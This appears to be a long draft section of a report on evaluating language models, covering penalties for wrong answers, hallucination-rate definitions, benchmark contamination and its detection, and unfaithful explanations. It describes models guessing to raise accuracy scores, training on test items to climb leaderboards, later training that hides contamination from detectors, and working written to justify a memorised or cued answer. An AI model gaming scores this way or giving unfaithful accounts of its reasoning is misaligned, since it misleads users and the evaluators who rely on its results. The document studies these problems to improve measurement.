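The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than the newer one but makes nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of about 0.04 points per error would be enough to reverse the ranking. The models were trained differently, so the comparison can't show that grading caused o4-mini's errors, but the accuracy figures reflect little of the difference between the two models.

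Both models have negative scores in the last column, so a model that abstained on every question would beat them with a score of zero. SimpleQA is hard for small models, and subtracting wrong answers from right ones produces low scores on a hard test.

### How common the incentive is

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks score "I don't know". Nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, the hardest part of MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10. An abstention can earn some credit, but the grading instructions suggest that it may score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations.

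Four of the ten evaluations use language models as graders, which may accept plausible wrong answers. This further increases the expected score from bluffing.

The survey covers only ten benchmarks, and abstention matters more in some than in others. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, such as a limit on length, which it rarely has a good reason to decline. In SWE-bench, the model writes a software patch, which is then tested. A developer might well prefer "I couldn't fix this" to a broken patch, but a patch that fails its tests is at least easy to catch. The survey is most relevant to tests of knowledge, such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where wrong answers are harder to spot.

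Kalai and colleagues explain why a separate hallucination test may not be enough to reduce hallucination. They compare hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" to open a reply. One test can get rid of that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests. Abstaining, however, lowers its scores on nearly all of them, so a developer who reduces hallucination by making a model abstain more will see its score rise on one test and fall on many.

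The survey shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it produces. In their post, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The effect comes through developers, who use scores to choose between training methods and model versions. Reinforcement learning with a binary reward encourages guessing more directly, because it applies the same scoring rule to the model during training.

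### How large a penalty should be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. Rearranging gives the penalty that produces any chosen threshold:

L = t/(1 − t)

A test designer who wants answers only above 75% confidence should therefore deduct 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for each error. The preprint gives 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3. The table applies the rule to an answer in which a model has 60% confidence.

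| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 1 = 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.60 − 0.40 × 9 = −3.00 | Abstain |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If an error earns 0 and an abstention earns t, answering is worthwhile only when p is above t.

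The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the audit described earlier, only 82.9% of the answers that GPT-5.6 Sol gave with at least 90% confidence were right. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, a model that followed the rule would give all of those answers and lose an average of 0.71 points on each.

Kalai and colleagues list several human exams that deduct points for wrong answers, or used to, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. The instructions for those exams state the penalty, so candidates know when a guess is worth making. Most earlier hallucination research that used penalties did not state them in the questions.

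### Telling the model the rule

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question itself. They instruct the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and they state the points for a right answer, an error and "I don't know". For t = 0, they instruct it to make its best guess. A question that includes its scoring rules has an open rubric.

Suppose a model with well-calibrated confidence answers 100 questions. Its confidence is 0.95 on 40 answers, 0.6 on 30 and 0.2 on the other 30, so 38, 18 and 6 of them are right, respectively. The table shows its total score under three policies.

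| Policy | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answer | 62 | 24 | −52 | −280 |
| Answer only the 40 surest | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Follow the stated threshold | 62 | 42 | 32 | 20 |

Each fixed policy scores badly in at least one column. If the test doesn't state its penalty, the model has to use one policy whatever the penalty is. If the test does state it, the same model can adjust its policy and get the best available score in every column. The main advantage of an open rubric is that a developer no longer has to give up accuracy on one test to reduce errors on another.

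It also lets a tester measure uncertainty without asking the model for a number. Kalai and colleagues define "behavioral calibration" as giving, at each threshold, the most useful response in which the model has at least that much confidence. A tester can check this by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers as the threshold rises. If a model makes the same errors at L = 1 and L = 9, it either ignored the instruction or was very confident in the answers it got wrong.

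Their second proposal is to add these instructions to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, not only to specialist hallucination tests. That would remove the penalty for abstaining from the scores that developers already compete on.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The most prominent test that penalises errors is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the penalty rule with L = 1. The paper that introduced the test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), reported that only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

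The test also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, so the denominator excludes right answers. For the two models above, the guesser's rate is 45/45, or 100%, and the abstainer's is 0%. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's rate would be about 99% by this definition. OpenAI's post also uses the term "hallucination rate" for o4-mini, but there it refers to the share of wrong answers among all questions, which is 75%. Hallucination rates from different tests can't be compared without checking the denominator.

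A model can have the highest accuracy and still have a high hallucination rate because the two figures cover different questions. Accuracy depends on how much the model knows, and the hallucination rate depends on how it responds when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy measured up to that point, 67.2%, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published figures.

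| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |

Fable 5.1 gained 1.8 points of right answers over Fable 5 and 1.8 points of wrong ones, so their net scores are level. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score about −4 and Fable 5 about −1, and a model that abstained on every question would beat both. The two models might score higher if the instructions stated this penalty, since they could then abstain more.

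The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test on both accuracy and net score. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. At most 4% of all Carbon's responses can therefore be wrong, compared with about 12% of Fable 5.2's. But Carbon's net score is lower than Fable 5.2's, so it must give considerably fewer right answers.

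Which of the two is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Suppose, for illustration, that Carbon gets 60% right. It would score 58 to Fable 5.2's 67 with a penalty of 1 per error, but 55 to 43 with a penalty of 3.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. One that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the revised test, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had a rate of 1%. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues observe that knowing one's limits can be easier for a small model. In their example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one that has learned some must judge each answer.

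The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong answers and 9 abstentions, roughly the figures for Fable 5.2, has a rate of 57% (12/21). If it correctly answers one of the 9 questions it had skipped and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60% (12/20), even though it has made no new errors. The share of wrong answers among those the model gives is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer. That share is about 13% here (12/91) and falls slightly with the extra right answer.

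Şenol and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using questions that a model has little or no chance of knowing, so few right answers distort the denominator. They score restraint (the share of responses that abstain or hedge), avoidance of unqualified false answers, and the calibration of the answers given. Combined scores for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models did very well at finding information in a document. Models with more restraint were not reliably better calibrated, but 14 models are too few to settle whether the two are related.

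### Has scoring changed since 2025?

It has changed in part. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the total weight, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. This weighting would reverse the ranking of the two imaginary models, because the abstainer would earn 10 points, 5 for accuracy and 5 for never hallucinating, while the guesser would earn 5.5, all for accuracy.

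Because the index uses the hallucination rate, a model's total can fall slightly when it gets another question right. In the example modelled on Fable 5.2, the extra right answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy but subtract 0.14 for the higher hallucination rate. By contrast, a right answer always raises the net score.

Other parts of the index are closer to the old pattern. Four of its tests, with 45% of the weight, count only whether the first attempt succeeds. One is a revised Humanity's Last Exam, whose original version was in the 2025 survey. Another test, of office software tasks, gives no credit if the model breaks something it should have left alone. Outside the index, a test of legal work now gives zero to any document with a material hallucination, however good the rest is. Both rules penalize a certain kind of error, but neither gives points for declining.

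OpenAI reported abstentions and errors alongside accuracy in its GPT-5 technical report, the source of the figures for o4-mini. Anthropic had Artificial Analysis test Claude Fable 5.1 before release, so it could see the hallucination rate along with the other results. Selecting models by such figures is a bigger step than publishing or seeing them. Hu and colleagues found that major model reports omit calibration metrics, which also suggests that change has been limited.

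The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 38 percentage points below that of Gemini 3 Pro. Such a large drop between closely related models suggests that developers can reduce guessing quickly. The drop came after AA-Omniscience appeared, but the timing alone doesn't show that the test prompted it.

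When AA-Omniscience launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate. By the following June, however, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's lead mainly to higher accuracy. Developers can lead on a net score through either a lower hallucination rate or higher accuracy.

### Objections to penalties

One objection is that any penalty is arbitrary. A wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film date, and no single L fits both. Accuracy is no less arbitrary, because it sets the penalty at zero. Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. They argue that a stated threshold makes grading objective even if someone picks it at random, since every model is graded by the same known rule. This addresses fairness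 to the models but leaves open how a leaderboard should combine scores at different thresholds into one ranking, and the comparison of Carbon and Fable 5.2 suggests that this choice can decide the winner. Publishing the score at each threshold would let readers choose the one closest to their own use.

A more serious worry is that models will learn to abstain only when the question states the scoring rules. People who ask a chatbot for a birthday don't state any, so a model trained on open rubrics could follow them perfectly and still guess everywhere else. Kalai and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this, because developers can put the threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it. A hospital could set the threshold to 0.9 and a quiz app could set it to 0. This helps only where a developer sets a threshold, so testers would still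 need to measure how often models guess when nobody has mentioned a penalty.

Abstaining also loses some correct answers, which a hallucination rate alone doesn't show. Under a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model that withholds an answer it holds with 0.6 confidence gives up 0.2 points on average, and its user gets no answer. The penalty rule reflects this loss, since abstaining on everything scores zero and a well-calibrated model can score higher by answering when its confidence is above the threshold. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini's error rate was 49 percentage points lower than o4-mini's and its accuracy was only 2 percentage points lower, a trade-off most users would probably accept.

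Besides answering or abstaining, a model can hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant, so Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a false trichotomy. "Sometime in autumn" would be a true and useful answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but a grader that requires an exact date would give it no credit. An answer with a confidence of 0.6 may still be useful to someone who can check it, provided the model reports its uncertainty.

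---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out the four-model *Nature* experiment because the researcher's tool rejected the article as "not to be used", with an instruction not to look for it elsewhere. I therefore used nothing from the supplied copy (S2), and the section relies on the 2025 preprint and OpenAI's post instead. Earlier sections cite the *Nature* article and may need checking.

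## Data contamination: test items in the training data

Data contamination is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. People use test scores to predict how a model will do on other questions, and a memorised answer is poor evidence of this. Penalising wrong answers discourages guessing, but it has no effect on questions whose answers the model has memorised.

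Contamination is often accidental, because developers gather training text from the web, where people post benchmarks along with their solutions. It can also be deliberate, since training on a benchmark is an easy way to rank higher on its leaderboard.

### Degrees of contamination

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for example, was built from material that was already public. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in a public Python project, and a model solves a task if its code changes pass a set of hidden tests. Training data could overlap with a task in several ways.

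| What the training data contain | Example | How it could help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The topic | Code and manuals for Django, a web framework | The model knows the project. |
| Metadata | Release notes that name a new parameter | The model can guess a requirement that the task leaves out. |
| The question without the answer | The bug report | The model may recognise the task but still has to solve it. |
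| The question with the answer | The bug report and the programmer's fix | The model can copy the fix. |
| A paraphrase | A blog post that explains the bug and the fix in other words | The model can copy the idea, and a search for matching text finds nothing. |

The first row is ordinary learning, since programmers who work on Django also read its code. Practice questions are harder to classify. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school mathematics problems like those in the GSM8K benchmark with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason to solve the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" only for training on the test items themselves. It calls other ways of optimising towards a benchmark, such as writing similar problems, "benchmaxxing".

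Whether training on similar problems undermines a test score depends on what the score is used to show. If a company wants a model to solve school mathematics problems, 10,000 practice problems are good training, and a high score on new problems accurately measures that ability. The same score is weaker evidence of general reasoning. Training on the test items themselves undermines both conclusions, because recalling an answer doesn't show that the model can solve another problem of the same kind.

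### Overlap does not always raise scores

Early analyses mostly looked for shared text. In *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), Singh and colleagues dropped the test items that overlapped most with the training data and recalculated the score on the rest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) followed their approach, searching Meta's pretraining data for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in test items. It estimated that 52% of Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google, was contaminated, but that this had almost no effect on the score. For HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short description, it estimated that 85% was contaminated and that this raised the score by about 14 points.

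Heavy overlap between the test and the training data can fail to raise a score for several reasons. The shared text may contain the question without its answer, the model may have been able to answer anyway, or a single copy among trillions of tokens may barely affect the model. The overlapping items may also be easier or harder than the rest, so comparing scores on the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of contamination. Researchers have to train models with and without the test items to isolate that effect.

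Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, compared two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained one on 15,000 clean examples of worked reasoning, and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of every question in six benchmarks, with solutions written by a stronger model. The clean copy averaged 42.47% and the contaminated copy averaged 53.27%. The last column shows a third model, trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

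| Benchmark | 15,000 clean examples | Clean examples plus the benchmarks | 1.2 million clean examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OlympiadBench | 50.8% | 58.5% | 63.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.7% | 59.1% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| Minerva Math | 34.0% | 44.5% | 37.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5% | 77.5% | 92.5% |

The contaminated model beat a model trained on almost 90 times as many examples on GPQA Diamond and Minerva Math. It gained nothing on AMC 2023, although its training data included all 40 of the competition's problems, and it still failed 60% of the problems it had trained on from the two AIME competitions. Memorising a long solution well enough to reproduce its result is evidently harder than memorising a date. (The GPQA figures in the last two columns are calculated from the published averages.)

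The effect of contamination also depended on how the model was exposed to the test questions. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions in each benchmark. Training on the questions with written solutions raised the average score over all the questions from 38.4% to 47.2%. A short run of reinforcement learning on the same questions, which rewarded right answers but never showed the model a solution, made no clear difference.

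### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

After OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, developers routinely reported scores on it when they released models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to stop too.

To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task for 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Each of the three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had access to the fix and could have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

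The other reason was faulty tasks. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. For example, some of the hidden tests called a function by a name that did not appear in the task description.

The faulty tests and the contamination made each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a faulty test that a model working only from the description will usually fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added it "maybe" around version 4.1 or 4.2. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark (59.4% of 138 is 82 out of 500). A model that had not seen the fixes would therefore have difficulty scoring above 84%, and the best published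 score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later retracted that recommendation because an audit suggested that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken. The best scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, with checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

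### Models that recite the test

The clearest recent evidence comes from base models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four of them a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test. A test item counted as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question and reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and even copied a misspelling, "examble", from one of them.

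The study then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Model | Average score | With leaked items marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The adjustment marks every leaked item wrong, which assumes that the model could not have solved it without the leak. ERNIE loses 16.6 points and drops from first to last, but the leaks may have contributed less than that to its score. On GSM8K, 80.1% of the items leaked, and the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. The remaining 17.2 points come from the 19.9% of items that did not leak, so ERNIE got about 86% of those right, compared with about 92% of the leaked items. If the unleaked items are a fair sample, the leaks added roughly 5 points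 to the GSM8K score, far fewer than the 74 that the adjustment removes.

That estimate could be too low, because ERNIE may have memorised other items without reproducing them exactly. The experiment is very strong evidence that ERNIE was trained on test items, but it can't show what the model would have scored without them.

Agents also show signs of contamination. In the study, Kimi K3.1 Pro attempted 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. On nine of them, its output included requirements that appeared in the hidden tests but not in its instructions or in anything it had read while working. The same happened on one task with its predecessor. A language model identified these cases, and some may reflect general knowledge rather than contamination. In one, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a piece in the style of Bach, but music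 textbooks also give such ranges.

### Detection and its limits

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour.

| Method | Sign of contamination | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text matching | The item appears in the training data. | It needs the data and misses paraphrases. |
| Completion | The model continues an item word for word. | A model can remember an answer without reciting the question. |
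| Loss | The model gives the text an unusually high probability. | Easy or ordinary text gets a high probability too. |
| Reference model | The model gives the text a higher probability than a similar clean model does. | A suitable clean model may not exist. |
| New or altered items | The score falls on the new version. | The new version may be harder. |

According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a systematic review of 55 studies concluded that no detection method works reliably across all types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

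Wang and colleagues showed that later training can easily hide signs of contamination. They trained models on half the questions in each benchmark and tested whether ten detection methods could tell that half from the other. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, for three of the methods. LiRA uses a reference model. Neighbor compares the probability of a response to the original question with its probability after paraphrases of the question. The first two columns are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the last is an average over four models that could reason at length before the researchers contaminated them.

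| Method | After contamination | After further reinforcement learning on clean data | Contaminated reasoning models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiRA | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Loss | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Neighbor | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The contaminated model still benefited from having trained on the test items after reinforcement learning. It averaged 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a clean model that had the same reinforcement learning. With more reinforcement learning steps, the loss method's performance fell to near chance.

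Wang and colleagues trace this effect to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. Right answers to unseen questions vary more in probability than right answers to memorised ones. Clipping reduces the influence of the unusual answers, so training concentrates on the typical ones, and the model's probabilities for unseen questions catch up with those for memorised questions. When the researchers removed clipping, the AUROC of the loss method fell only from 0.75 to 0.73, which supports this explanation.

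Contamination was hard to detect in the reasoning models in the last column even without reinforcement learning. Training one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on half the questions raised its average score from 48.4% to 60.1%. But the probabilities of its responses rose about as much on the unseen half as on the half used for training, so detectors had little basis for telling the two apart. Detection worked somewhat better on general knowledge questions, which require less reasoning, with an AUROC of up to 0.76.

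### PaCoST: contamination as excess confidence

Confidence itself can be a sign of contamination. Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, assume that a model is more confident about questions it has trained on than about the same questions in other words. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model rephrases every question in a benchmark without changing the right answer.
2. The model under test answers both versions.
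3. For each version, the researchers compute P(True), the probability that the model assigns to its own answer being right.
4. A paired t-test checks whether confidence is higher, on average, for the original questions.

If d is the difference in confidence for one question (original minus rephrased), the test statistic is

t = (average of d) ÷ (standard deviation of d ÷ √n)

where n is the number of questions. Suppose that confidence is 0.02 higher on average for the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 400 questions, t is 0.02 ÷ 0.0075, or 2.67, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. With 100 questions, t is 1.33 and the probability is about 9%, which is above the usual cut-off of 5%. The result depends on the number of questions as well as on the size of the difference, so a very low probability doesn't imply that contamination has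 raised the score by much.

To check the method, Zhang and colleagues deliberately contaminated two models. They chose WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, because it was newer than the models. They trained each model on the answers to 1,000 of the biology questions and held out 400 other questions. The table shows the p-values, the probabilities of seeing such a difference by chance.

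| Model | 1,000 trained questions | 400 held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, after training | 0.00000006 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, after training | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, before training | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, before training | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The test found contamination in both cases where it existed and raised no false alarms. It also worked with samples of only 100 questions.

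Zhang and colleagues then tested ten public models on six well-known benchmarks. In 24 of the 60 combinations, the p-value was below 0.05, while chance alone would produce about three. Either contamination was widespread or something else, such as awkward paraphrasing, made even clean models less confident about the rephrased questions. Human annotators checked the quality of the paraphrases, and the test did not flag the clean models on WMDP, but questions from other benchmarks may be harder to rephrase well.

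For newer models, the bigger problem is PaCoST's assumption that the extra confidence from training on a question stays with its original wording. The reasoning models in Wang and colleagues' experiment also became more confident about unseen questions that resembled their training questions. A paraphrase resembles the original even more closely, so confidence in both versions might rise together and leave no difference to detect. Wang and colleagues did not test PaCoST, and the nearest method they tried, Neighbor, performed at chance even when other methods worked. However, Neighbor had to classify individual questions, while PaCoST can detect differences too small to show up in any one question because it pools a whole benchmark.

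PaCoST also can't identify which items leaked, and it needs output probabilities that many developers don't provide. CoDeC, which *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses to check its own benchmarks, doesn't use paraphrases. It compares the probability a model gives a test item alone with the probability it gives the same item when another from the benchmark comes first. The added item should raise the probability less if the model has memorised the benchmark than if the benchmark is unfamiliar.

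### What contamination does to measured calibration

If a model answers memorised test questions with unusually high confidence and accuracy, those questions distort tests of its confidence as well as tests of its ability.

| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorised | 300 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 points |
| New | 700 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 20 points |
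| All | 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.845 | 14 points |

The test shows 14 points of overconfidence, but users with new questions will experience 20.

The effect on discrimination is worse. Suppose every memorised answer has a confidence of 0.95 and every new one 0.80. The AUROC over the whole test is 0.68, which makes the confidence scores look somewhat useful for finding errors, but on new questions it is 0.5 because all the answers have the same score. The whole-test figure is higher only because the memorised answers have both higher confidence and fewer errors.

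Memorisation can also raise accuracy without raising stated confidence. If the model stated 0.80 for the memorised questions too, its average confidence would be 0.80 and its measured overconfidence would be only 9.5 points. A developer who used this test to correct the confidence scores would lower 0.80 to 0.705, which would still be 10.5 points too high for new questions.

Memorisation could partly explain why models looked underconfident on the SciQ science questions. Michael and colleagues think the SciQ answers are even more likely to be in the models' training data than the life tables behind LifeEval, but they did not test whether memorisation caused the underconfidence.

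The researchers did screen LifeEval, where models guess a person's age at death. A keyword search flagged 6,244 of the 8,261 responses as possibly drawing on the US life tables, but many of these mentioned such data only generally. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge how far each response relied on specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence in 1,846 responses, weak evidence in 2,225 and no evidence in 4,188. The published counts leave out two responses. The share with strong evidence ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3 to 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

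When Michael and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 4,188 responses with no evidence of contamination, they still found overconfidence and the hard-easy effect. The reasoning models kept most of their advantage, with an average ECE of 0.044 compared with 0.133 for chat models. But only 116 of the 2,253 responses from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 remained. Those responses also had lower average accuracy than the models' full sets, which suggests that the remaining questions were harder.

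A more basic weakness is that the screen relies on what the models wrote, so it could miss a memorised value that a model used without mentioning it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the responses of all 11 models in the study, including its own.

Whether knowing the life tables counts as contamination is debatable, since an actuary could legitimately use them to make better estimates. But LifeEval also takes its correct answers from these tables, so a model that recalls them can be well calibrated on LifeEval and still be poor at judging its confidence when it has no such table.

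### Correcting scores by spiking the training data

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate what a model would have scored without contamination. A developer inserts randomly chosen test items into the training data a known number of times. After training, the developer runs a detection method on those items and on others that were kept out. Because the developer knows which items were inserted, it can convert the method's raw scores into probabilities that an item leaked.

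The corrected score replaces each item's result with

P(leaked) × P(right without the leak) + (1 − P(leaked)) × observed result

and averages over all the items. The observed result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model gets an item right, the probability that it leaked is 0.9, and a second predictor estimates a 40% chance that the model would have got it right anyway. The item then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 instead of 1.

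A simpler correction gives less weight to items that probably leaked, and doesn't predict how the model would have done on them otherwise. This works if the leaked items are typical. In the invented benchmark, dropping the 300 memorised questions gives a score of 60%. But if those questions were unusually hard, and the model would have got only 30% of them right without the leak, the clean score would be 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 51%, which is 9 points lower. The formula above can correct for this if its predictions about the leaked items are accurate.

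Wei and colleagues tested these corrections on the Hubble models, which come in pairs. The two models in a pair had the same training, except that one model's data also included test items from five benchmarks, with up to 256 copies of each item. The clean model's score shows what the contaminated model would have scored without those items. The researchers simulated tests of 500 items, 30% of them contaminated, and measured how far each corrected score was from the clean model's score. Under strong contamination, the full formula tended to be the most accurate, though not in every case. When the contaminated items were easy, making no correction often worked well because the model would have got them right anyway.

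Ten inserted items were enough to calibrate the simple detection methods, and passages from Wikipedia often worked as well as test items. Predicting whether the model would have been right without the leak took much more data. Detection depended heavily on the number of copies. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the AUROC of the loss method was 0.53 for items that appeared once, 0.72 for those that appeared 16 times, and 1.00 for those that appeared 64 or 256 times.

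This approach estimates the amount of contamination, with an error estimate, rather than giving only a yes-or-no answer. But the error estimates come from simulations in which the twin's score is available. A developer with one commercial model has no twin, so it would have to assume that its own errors are similar to those in the simulations.

Training that hides contamination should also be less of a problem for this method than for most others. If later reinforcement learning weakened a detection method, the developer could see this from the inserted items, as long as they went through the same training as the accidental leaks. The probabilities would then be nearly equal for all items, and the simpler correction would barely change the score, but the developer would at least know that it could not tell how inflated the score was. However, only developers can insert the items, so spiking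 depends on their honesty, and a developer that trained on a benchmark to raise its leaderboard rank has little reason to correct its score.

### Uncertainty about scores or about answers?

If a model has memorised the right answer to a benchmark question, a user who asks that question gets the right answer, and high confidence in it is justified. But it is a mistake to expect the same accuracy on new questions. Contamination is therefore a reason to attach uncertainty to test scores, and the usual margin of error doesn't account for it. In the invented benchmark, that margin is about 3 points either way, while memorisation raises the score 10.5 points above the accuracy on new questions.

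The case for uncertainty scores on individual answers is stronger when a model applies a memorised answer to a question that has changed. In one experiment in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers edited Terminal-Bench tasks to contradict a rule from the hidden tests, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. Another experiment compared results on 89 familiar coding tasks and on versions with different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may have come from the changed tasks being harder, but a user whose request resembles a well-known problem could still get the solution to that problem instead of their own.

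A warning would help that user, but existing uncertainty scores may not provide it. If the model recalls the same old solution every time, semantic entropy will be low, as with other repeated errors. PaCoST relies on models being more confident about what they have memorised. These experiments did not measure confidence, so some confidence score might still fall when a memorised solution conflicts with the request. For code, running tests written for the new requirements would be a more direct check.

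## Explanations that do not show how the answer was reached

A model that has memorised the answer to a problem can still write several lines of working that seem to derive it. The working may be correct even though the model did not use it to reach the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output.

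Suppose a model switches its answer to a multiple-choice chemistry question from C to B because the prompt includes the line "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model justifies B with a coherent account of reaction rates, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because it omits the line that caused the switch. "I chose B because the professor did" would be a faithful explanation, but few chemists would accept it as a reason for B.

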